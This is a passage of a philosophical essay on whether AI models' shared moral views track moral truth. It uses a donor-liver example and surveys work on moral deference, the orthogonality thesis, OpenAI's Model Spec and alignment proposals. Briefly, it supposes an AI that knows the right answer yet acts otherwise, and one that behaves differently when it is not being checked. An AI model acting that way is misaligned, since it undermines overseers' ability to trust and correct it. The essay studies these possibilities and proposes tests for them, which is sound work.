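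The argument is stronger for models than for people in one respect, because developers can test how a model's values might have turned out by training another one. Koon had to guess at the human case from chimpanzees and bonobos. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political preferences shifted, including on new questions. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training moved the values of different model families in different directions. So a model's moral answers could easily have been different. If moral truths don't vary with a company's training choices, that is a reason to doubt that the answers are safe in Clarke-Doane's sense.

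Approval explains only part of what the models have learned. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models, some before and some after post-training. It found that models already distinguished care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity before post-training, in ways that matched how people label such cases. Post-training then changed parts of this structure. When the researchers strengthened the activity linked to one of these concerns, the model's moral answers shifted accordingly, so the structure affects what models conclude. Models seem to learn moral categories from human writing in general, and companies then change how much weight each category gets. That would explain why models have so much in common and still cluster by company.

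A defender of the models can reply that human writing may contain moral knowledge. A model learns where the Danube ends by predicting text, and it would have learned something false if the text had been false. Yet its belief is reliable, because what people write about the Danube ultimately depends on people who have seen the river. A student can likewise learn chemistry from a textbook without doing experiments. Human writing about slavery includes testimony from enslaved people and arguments that changed the minds of people who had profited from slavery. If these helped humanity learn that slavery is wrong, a model trained on them can learn it too. It might improve on its sources by comparing more arguments than any person could read.

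This reply refutes the claim that training on human opinion is enough to make a model's moral beliefs worthless. But it makes the worth of those beliefs depend on the quality of human moral writing, so any doubt about human moral knowledge is also a doubt about what the models believe. It also doesn't make agreement between models independent confirmation of those beliefs.

Comparing many arguments can remove mistakes that only some writers make, but it is less likely to remove prejudices that nearly all of them share. A model could detect that a common prejudice conflicts with other things people believe, as reformers have done. It would still need a reason to give up the prejudice rather than the other beliefs, and training that rewards approval encourages it to keep whichever its judges prefer.

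### What independently trained models could show

Agreement between models would be stronger evidence of convergence if they had learned from different sources. Huang and colleagues found a match between American and Chinese models, but this is weak evidence because developers in both countries use much of the same text from the internet. A better experiment would train several models, each on writing from a different tradition that had little contact with the others, and would leave out post-training on moral questions. Researchers would first confirm that the models disagreed about ethics. They would then improve the models' reasoning using only mathematics and programming, where automatic checks can reward correct answers, and test whether the moral disagreements shrank.

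Suppose one model at first favoured Mozi's impartial concern and another favoured Mencius's special duties to family, and both moved to the same view as their reasoning improved. Neither shared text nor human approval would easily explain the change. Researchers could also address Williams's question about what best explains an agreement by giving the models both good and bad arguments. If the models changed their minds after good arguments but not after equally persuasive ones with a hidden flaw, the quality of the arguments would explain the agreement much better than imitation would.

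The models' agreement might still reflect attitudes that natural selection gave to everyone, since all human traditions come from people with the same evolutionary history. Training on mathematics might also bias the models towards considerations that are easy to count. If they all became utilitarians, it would be unclear whether they had found a good argument or had simply learned to prefer problems with numerical answers. Researchers could test for this bias by improving the models' reasoning in other ways, such as with legal or historical problems, and seeing whether they reached the same moral views.

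The models might also keep disagreeing, as Smith's Shinger and Shcanlon did. If the models came to agree about proofs while their moral disagreements hardly changed, that would be direct evidence that better reasoning does much less to settle ethics than mathematics. It would not prove that there are no moral truths, or that more capable models would never agree. A mixed result seems more likely, in which models from different traditions agree that slavery is wrong but disagree about whether Marta may stop. Researchers would then know which of the moral views that current models share depend least on the particular text those models were trained on.

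## What follows for relying on AI moral reasoning

People already ask AI systems for moral advice, though no one has yet run the experiments that would explain why the systems agree. How far to trust the advice depends partly on that explanation and partly on the task. Hospital staff can check an AI system's work when it helps apply their rules for allocating donated livers, but they have much less to check it against when it tells them which rules to adopt.

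### One liver and two patients

Suppose a donated liver would suit either of two patients. Dana is 35 and would gain about 15 years of life from it. Ruth is 62 and would gain about 8, but she will probably die within months without it. The hospital gives each patient one point for every year she would gain, plus 5 points if she is likely to die within a year. Dana scores 15 and Ruth scores 8 + 5 = 13, so the liver goes to Dana.

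An AI system reviewing the decision might notice that Ruth's estimate comes from an old table, and that recent patients like her have gained 11 years. Her score is then 16, and she gets the liver. The system has changed the verdict by correcting a fact, and a doctor can confirm the correction from the records. The system can also work out from the rule that, with the new figure, Ruth comes first whenever the urgency bonus is more than 4 points, because 15 − 11 = 4.

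The system might also expose an inconsistency. Suppose the hospital has promised that no patient will rank lower because of a disability. Some disabilities shorten people's lives even after a successful transplant, so a rule that counts years of life gained will rank these patients lower. Once the system points this out, the staff can see for themselves that the rule breaks the promise.

They still have to decide whether to change the rule or the promise, and how many points urgency deserves. The system can recommend 5 points, explain why, and show that the recommendation fits the hospital's other policies. But 3 points would give the liver to Dana again, and no medical record or calculation could show that 5 is fairer.

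Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate two problems that tests of AI moral reasoning often mix. The value problem is to predict how likely someone in a given population is to give a particular judgment on a question. The norm problem is to derive a judgment validly from the principles of a moral theory and the relevant features of the case. A model could correctly predict which option most people would choose without being able to justify that choice under any theory. It could also derive a different choice from a theory that most people reject. A survey can test the prediction and experts can test the derivation, but neither test shows whether the theory is correct.

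Derivations are harder to check when the principles are vaguer than a points system. Kierans and colleagues point out that a concern about harm can lead to very different verdicts. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means no matter how much harm that would prevent, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. Researchers have no shared record of what each theory implies in particular cases, so each new test uses its own version.

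Even when the principle is clear, people should check an AI system's logic. Galatolo and colleagues asked 18 open models whether a given argument correctly showed that an action satisfied or violated a precept. The best model agreed with the human judges about 71% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and did not reason at length before answering, so current ones would probably do better.

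AI systems can also point out considerations that people have overlooked. When Zhu and Lazar compared lists of considerations for 100 dilemmas, a model's list included, on average, about five that the experts' list lacked and omitted about two that the experts had included. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which considerations were missing and also scored best, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. A longer list also isn't necessarily better. If a model mentions that Ruth is raising her grandson, the staff can check that fact, but whether it should affect her place in the queue is again a question about principles.

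### Why the systems agree, and what to do about it

Suppose the hospital asks several leading models whether urgent patients should come before those who would gain more years, and they all say yes.

If the models agree because each has separately tracked the moral truth, their agreement is good evidence. Someone with no firm opinion could reasonably adopt their view, and someone who disagreed should at least become less confident. A company could use the shared verdict to look for mistakes in its other systems. A government could treat the verdict as expert advice but would still have reason to leave the decision to officials whom voters can remove. People who may die on a waiting list are entitled to an explanation from someone accountable for the policy, even if the policy is right.

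AI models might agree on a moral question only because they learned from the same text or because their developers rewarded similar answers. Their errors would then be correlated, so their agreement would be little better evidence than one model's opinion. A person should judge the reasons and ignore the number of models that give them. A company should not count a second model's approval as an independent review of the first. A government should be wary of letting every hospital rely on such models, because the same mistake would then affect patients everywhere. Hospitals with separate committees are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

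If the models disagree, a person can ask which premise they disagree about. This is useful even to someone who trusts none of them, because one model may only have misread the survival figures. A company that builds one of the models should tell hospitals that the model's verdict depends on choices the company made. A government would have to settle the matter as it settles other disputes among citizens, by a procedure that the losing side can accept.

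One way to tell which of these situations we are in is to change what the models start from. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one small model on answers revised to fit different constitutions, which are written statements of principle. One constitution was consequentialist, one Kantian and one based on virtue, and a fourth was based on serving human goals and accepting human authority. Each version learned from only 1,000 examples, half of them unrelated to safety. The versions tended to endorse the ethical outlook of their own constitution, even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

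A model's verdict can depend on a fairly small amount of training, and the outlook it learns spreads well beyond the cases in the training examples. But Del Pinal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and did not test whether better reasoning would bring the versions back into agreement. Someone could repeat the experiment with a stronger model and ask each version about livers. If they all gave the same verdict, the constitution would not explain the agreement, although their shared training text still might.

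Another way is to test whether a model responds to the right features of a case. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and their co-authors identify three challenges for such tests. One is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Explaining the paper to UAB Reporter (2026), co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Models are trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so researchers need cases that no model has seen. The paper's example involves artificial insemination and very unusual family relationships.

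Haas and colleagues also want researchers to vary each case in many ways, some that matter morally and some that don't. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine when you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. In the liver case, researchers could change Ruth's chance of surviving the operation, which should affect the answer, and the day of the operation, which should not. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise think existing tests may miss the abilities that an AI adviser needs.

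Such tests could reveal that a model is only repeating familiar answers, but they can't show that it has found the moral truth, because the researchers must already have decided which features matter. Most people would agree about Mondays but not about Ruth's age, so a model that ignored her age would seem competent to only some examiners. Haas and colleagues recognise this problem of pluralism and suggest that different cultures may need different tests of moral competence.

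Lu suggests looking for originality when judging whether an AI system has its own ethics. Observers attributed Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov to rapid calculation, but after AlphaGo beat the best Go players, professionals began to study and adopt its moves. Lu thinks it might be reasonable to say that an AI system had its own ethics if it developed its own moral principles, applied them to new cases and changed how people think. But Go players had good reason to study AlphaGo's strange moves because it kept winning. If a system proposed an equally strange way to allocate donor livers, we would have no similar record to consult, and people who came to accept the proposal might have been persuaded by a bad argument.

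Until someone finds a better test, a hospital should assume that the models agree partly because they learned from much of the same text. It knows that their training overlapped, but it has no comparable evidence that they track moral truth.

### Taking someone else's word about right and wrong

Perhaps we shouldn't simply obey even a reliable adviser. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and has just realised that it might be wrong. Instead of thinking the question through, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. If Eleanor gives up meat only because of what her friend said,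 Hills thinks she does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right.

Sarah McGrath finds moral deference puzzling because we routinely defer about other things. Nobody minds if you believe that a restaurant is closed on Sundays only because a friend told you so. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, so it should be just as natural to take their word for it. McGrath has also argued that we have no independent way to tell who these people are. You can check a weather forecaster's record by looking out of the window, but to check someone's record on ethics, you have to use your own moral judgment.

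In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch imagines someone who tends to support each new war and regret it later, while a friend has usually been right from the start. Enoch argues that when the next war comes, this person should trust the friend, because doing so makes him less likely to support something terrible. Insisting on working it out for himself would put his own moral achievement ahead of the people who might die. Paulina Sliwa adds that people often ask for moral advice without seeming odd, for instance when they suspect that anger or self-interest is affecting their judgment.

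Enoch seems right when other people's lives are at stake. If the hospital had excellent evidence that a system judged such cases better than its committee, it would be strange to let patients die so that the committee could understand ethics better. But his example also depends on the man who supports wars having a record of past mistakes, which he can recognise because he later changed his mind. Few people have this kind of evidence about a machine.

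Hills's objection applies more to a machine that only gives verdicts than to one that explains them. Eleanor could ask an AI system why eating meat is wrong and keep raising objections until she could make the case herself. A good explanation would help her even if it wasn't what had caused the system's verdict. Galatolo and colleagues favour an assistant of this kind, which supports people's own thinking, partly because people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the ability to make them. They also criticise an assistant that only applies the principles its user provides, because it could become an echo chamber. Someone would also have to stop such an assistant from serving a user who wants as much suffering as possible, and deciding which principles it should refuse to apply would require a moral judgment.

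Now suppose a system gives the hospital a valid argument that a surgeon may secretly kill one healthy visitor because his organs would save five patients. The conclusion is repugnant, but nobody on the committee can say which premise is false.

The committee's failure to find the mistake is some evidence for the conclusion, but perhaps not much. Suppose the argument has five independent premises, each of which seems 90% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The committee can't consistently accept this figure and be 99% certain that the killing would be wrong. It has to revise one of these judgments, and it may reasonably decide that it was too confident about the premises. It could also ask the system for the best argument on the other side. If it can't refute that one either, it has mainly learned that the system argues better than the committee does.

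The committee might also give weight to the verdict itself. Suppose it was 5% confident in the conclusion beforehand, and that the system is right about such yes-or-no questions 90% of the time. Its confidence should then rise to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

If a second system, equally reliable and fully independent, reached the same verdict, the figure would rise to 81%, but it would stay at 32% if the second system was bound to agree with the first. So whether the committee should believe the conclusion could depend entirely on why the systems agree. It also depends on the 90% reliability figure, which McGrath argues nobody knows how to measure.

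Even at 81%, the surgeon should not kill anyone. Enoch's case for deference is that it lowers the risk of wronging people, which supports some kinds of deference much more than others. A hospital that receives an AI system's argument against a common practice can stop the practice, if that is easy to do, while it considers the argument further. But if it kills someone because of such an argument, it can't undo the killing when it discovers a mistake. This answer is incomplete, because the five patients will die if the surgeon does nothing, and someone convinced by the argument will say that caution caused their deaths. Still, a hospital would be dangerous if it killed a visitor whenever it couldn't rebut an argument for doing so, even if it usually argued well.

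People should also check that they are reacting to the conclusion and not to its source. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed less with moral judgments they believed came from AI, whether or not that belief was correct. They also tended to disagree with reasoning about costs and benefits, possibly because they expected such reasoning from a machine. A committee could reduce this bias by mixing the system's arguments with human-written ones and removing the names.

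### Knowing what is right and doing it

The discussion so far applies to AI systems that give advice for people to act on. Increasingly, AI systems act on their own, and a system that can correctly identify which patient should get a donor liver might still give it to a different patient.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system with this skill could pass any ethics exam and have no interest in behaving ethically.

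An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues against a version of this thesis.

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
3. So more intelligent agents tend to have more true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a very good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
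5. So superintelligent agents are likely to have final goals that fit true moral beliefs.
6. So superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

The third step assumes that intelligence helps with moral facts as it does with other facts. People who accept the debunking arguments deny this. The fourth step relies on motivational internalism, and the essay accepts that someone who rejects internalism can reject this step. It also describes a weaker version, in which a moral belief gives a rational agent some motive that other motives can outweigh. This version is easier to believe, but it means a system might regret giving the liver to the wrong patient and still do it.

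The word "tend" also causes trouble, because two tendencies don't always combine into a third. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral belief, which has a correlation of 0.5 with moral goals. The correlation between intelligence and moral goals could then be anything from −0.5 to 1. It could be negative if, for example, intelligence also made agents better at finding excuses. The essay's claim is that intelligence causes true beliefs, not just that it correlates with them, but a cause can also have effects that work against each other.

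One reader of the essay raised the more basic objection that believing an objectively privileged moral system forbids killing is different from believing that killing is wrong. An anthropologist can describe a society's taboos perfectly without feeling bound by them, and an AI system might regard the true morality in the same way. Internalists can reply that such a system doesn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which may be the correct use of the word "judge" but doesn't make the system any safer.

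Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, defends the orthogonality thesis without denying that intelligence helps people learn about ethics. He mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. (The example is less clear than it looks, because the Nazis drove out many scientists for being Jewish, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported Hitler.) Dung allows that a superintelligence might know which goals are moral and be able to reconsider its own, but argues that it would usually have no reason to change them. Someone who wants his football team to win would be unwise to start supporting the other side, because that would make his team less likely to win. Similarly, a system whose only final goal has nothing to do with morality would serve that goal badly by becoming moral.

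This argument works against the view that a clever system would choose moral goals for strategic reasons. It is less effective against the idea that goals can change without being chosen. A man who comes to see what his cruelty does to people may lose his taste for it, even though losing it does not serve his existing goals. Dung replies separately to the argument from realism and internalism. He describes most of his case as negative, in that it removes reasons to expect a superintelligence to be moral. He is more tentative about what systems built with present methods would want.

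People who rely on an AI system need to test its conduct as well as its opinions. A hospital, for example, could let the system manage a simulated waiting list and see whether it follows the rule it recommended, even when nobody seems to be checking. The hospital could also test what the system does when it must follow a different rule from the one it recommended. A system with mistaken views about urgency might still be a safe assistant if it reliably applied the hospital's policy and told the staff where it disagreed.

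### OpenAI's answer

This is roughly what OpenAI wants from its own models. Its Model Spec, the public guidelines for their behavior, sets a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the businesses that use its models, then the user's. Some rules are fixed, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb, but most are defaults that businesses or users can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

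OpenAI expects that even much more capable models will need published rules, not just a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It thinks intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects like mathematics, which have objective standards of success. But models often work in situations with no single moral answer that everyone can agree on, and "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Publishing the rules also lets people criticise and change them.

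OpenAI's policy is clearer about moral agreement than about moral truth. A moral realist could accept that people will go on disagreeing and still think that one side is right. The policy makes sense whether or not one side is right, because a company that can't prove its moral views to the public has reason not to impose them through a product that so many people use. For the same reason, OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own decisions rather than steer them.

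The policy can't make the models morally neutral. Under the Model Spec, a model asked to help with a business plan for a tobacco company should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Many people would support that rule and many would not, so choosing it means taking a side. Somebody also has to decide which rules no user can change. According to ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), technology companies are increasingly turning to religions for guidance. This gives more people a say, but the companies still choose whose advice to take.

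OpenAI reports being pleasantly surprised that its staff can often reach real consensus on the Model Spec once they write down the trade-offs precisely. This fits the liver case, where precise figures showed that the dispute was about whether urgency deserves more than 4 points. The staff's agreement is weak evidence about people in general, since those who choose to work at one company have more in common than its users do.

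### Plans that need agreement and plans that don't

Some proposals for much more powerful AI systems depend on convergence. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such a system should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. The system would act where these idealised wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. The proposal could work without moral truths, but only if people's wishes converge enough to give the system something to do. If Ivo and Lena still disagreed about promises after this improvement, the system would leave Marta to make up her own mind.

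Bostrom discusses the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of indirect normativity, in which designers specify a way of finding values instead of the values themselves. Another of his examples is to tell the system to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. This requires moral facts and a system able to discover them, but it doesn't require people to agree. It would fail if error theory were true, so the designers would have to add an instruction for that case. Even if error theory were false, morality could require something dreadful for us, and the system would do it. Bostrom therefore also considers a system that would follow our extrapolated wishes as long as they were morally permissible.

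Both proposals require people to trust a conclusion they can't check, about principles themselves as well as their implications. They would also be hard to test on a small scale, because a system that has correctly extrapolated our wishes may look the same as one that has persuaded us to adopt new ones.

Other proposals try to do without convergence. One is to treat moral theories as uncertain hypotheses. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that, where theories can be compared, we should choose the act with the highest expected value, weighting each theory by how likely we think it is to be true. Suppose the hospital is 70% confident that it should save as many years of life as possible and 30% confident that it should help whoever is in most danger. Giving the liver to Dana is better by 4 units under the first theory, one for each extra year,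 while giving it to Ruth is better by x units under the second. The hospital should choose Dana if 0.7 × 4 is greater than 0.3 × x, which is true when x is less than about 9.3.

There is no obvious way to set x, because the theory that puts danger first doesn't measure its verdicts in years. Ivo and Lena would also assign different probabilities to the theories, so they could follow the same method and choose different patients. Each of them can use the method to act on doubts they already have, but it doesn't give them a way to decide how to act together.

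Contractualist proposals address that problem. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to approximate the agreement that the people affected would reach in a fair negotiation. One way to define the ideal agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose one liver policy gives younger patients a gain of 8 and older patients a gain of 2, while another gives them 5 and 4. The first policy has the larger total, 10 against 9, but the second has the larger product, 20 against 16, so it is the Nash solution.

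The ranking doesn't change if one side measures its gains on a different scale, so nobody has to decide how much a younger patient's gain is worth compared with an older one's. But the ranking depends on what happens without an agreement. If younger patients could secure a gain of 4 on their own, perhaps by going abroad, their gains from the two policies would fall to 4 and 1. The products would be 4 × 2 = 8 and 1 × 4 = 4, so the first policy would win. It may be realistic that people with better alternatives get better terms, but it isn't obviously fair.

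Levine and colleagues accept that full negotiation is usually too slow and expensive. A system should follow settled rules in routine cases, simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual, and bring in real people when the stakes are high and nothing similar has happened before. They mention public health bodies that negotiate over how to share limited resources, and citizens' assemblies. An AI system could help such an assembly by working out what each proposed bonus would mean for patients like Dana and Ruth, and the members could then choose one themselves. A simulated negotiation is harder to trust, because the system would be guessing what people would say and might give everyone opinions it had learned from the same text.

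Pluralist proposals go further and don't aim for a single answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes models that present the whole range of reasonable answers, models that adopt whichever outlook the user asks for, and models whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. Any of these might suit Marta, who could hear from both Ivo and Lena before making up her mind. They are less useful to the hospital, which has to give the liver to one patient. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, and Caligula would object to that decision whoever made it.
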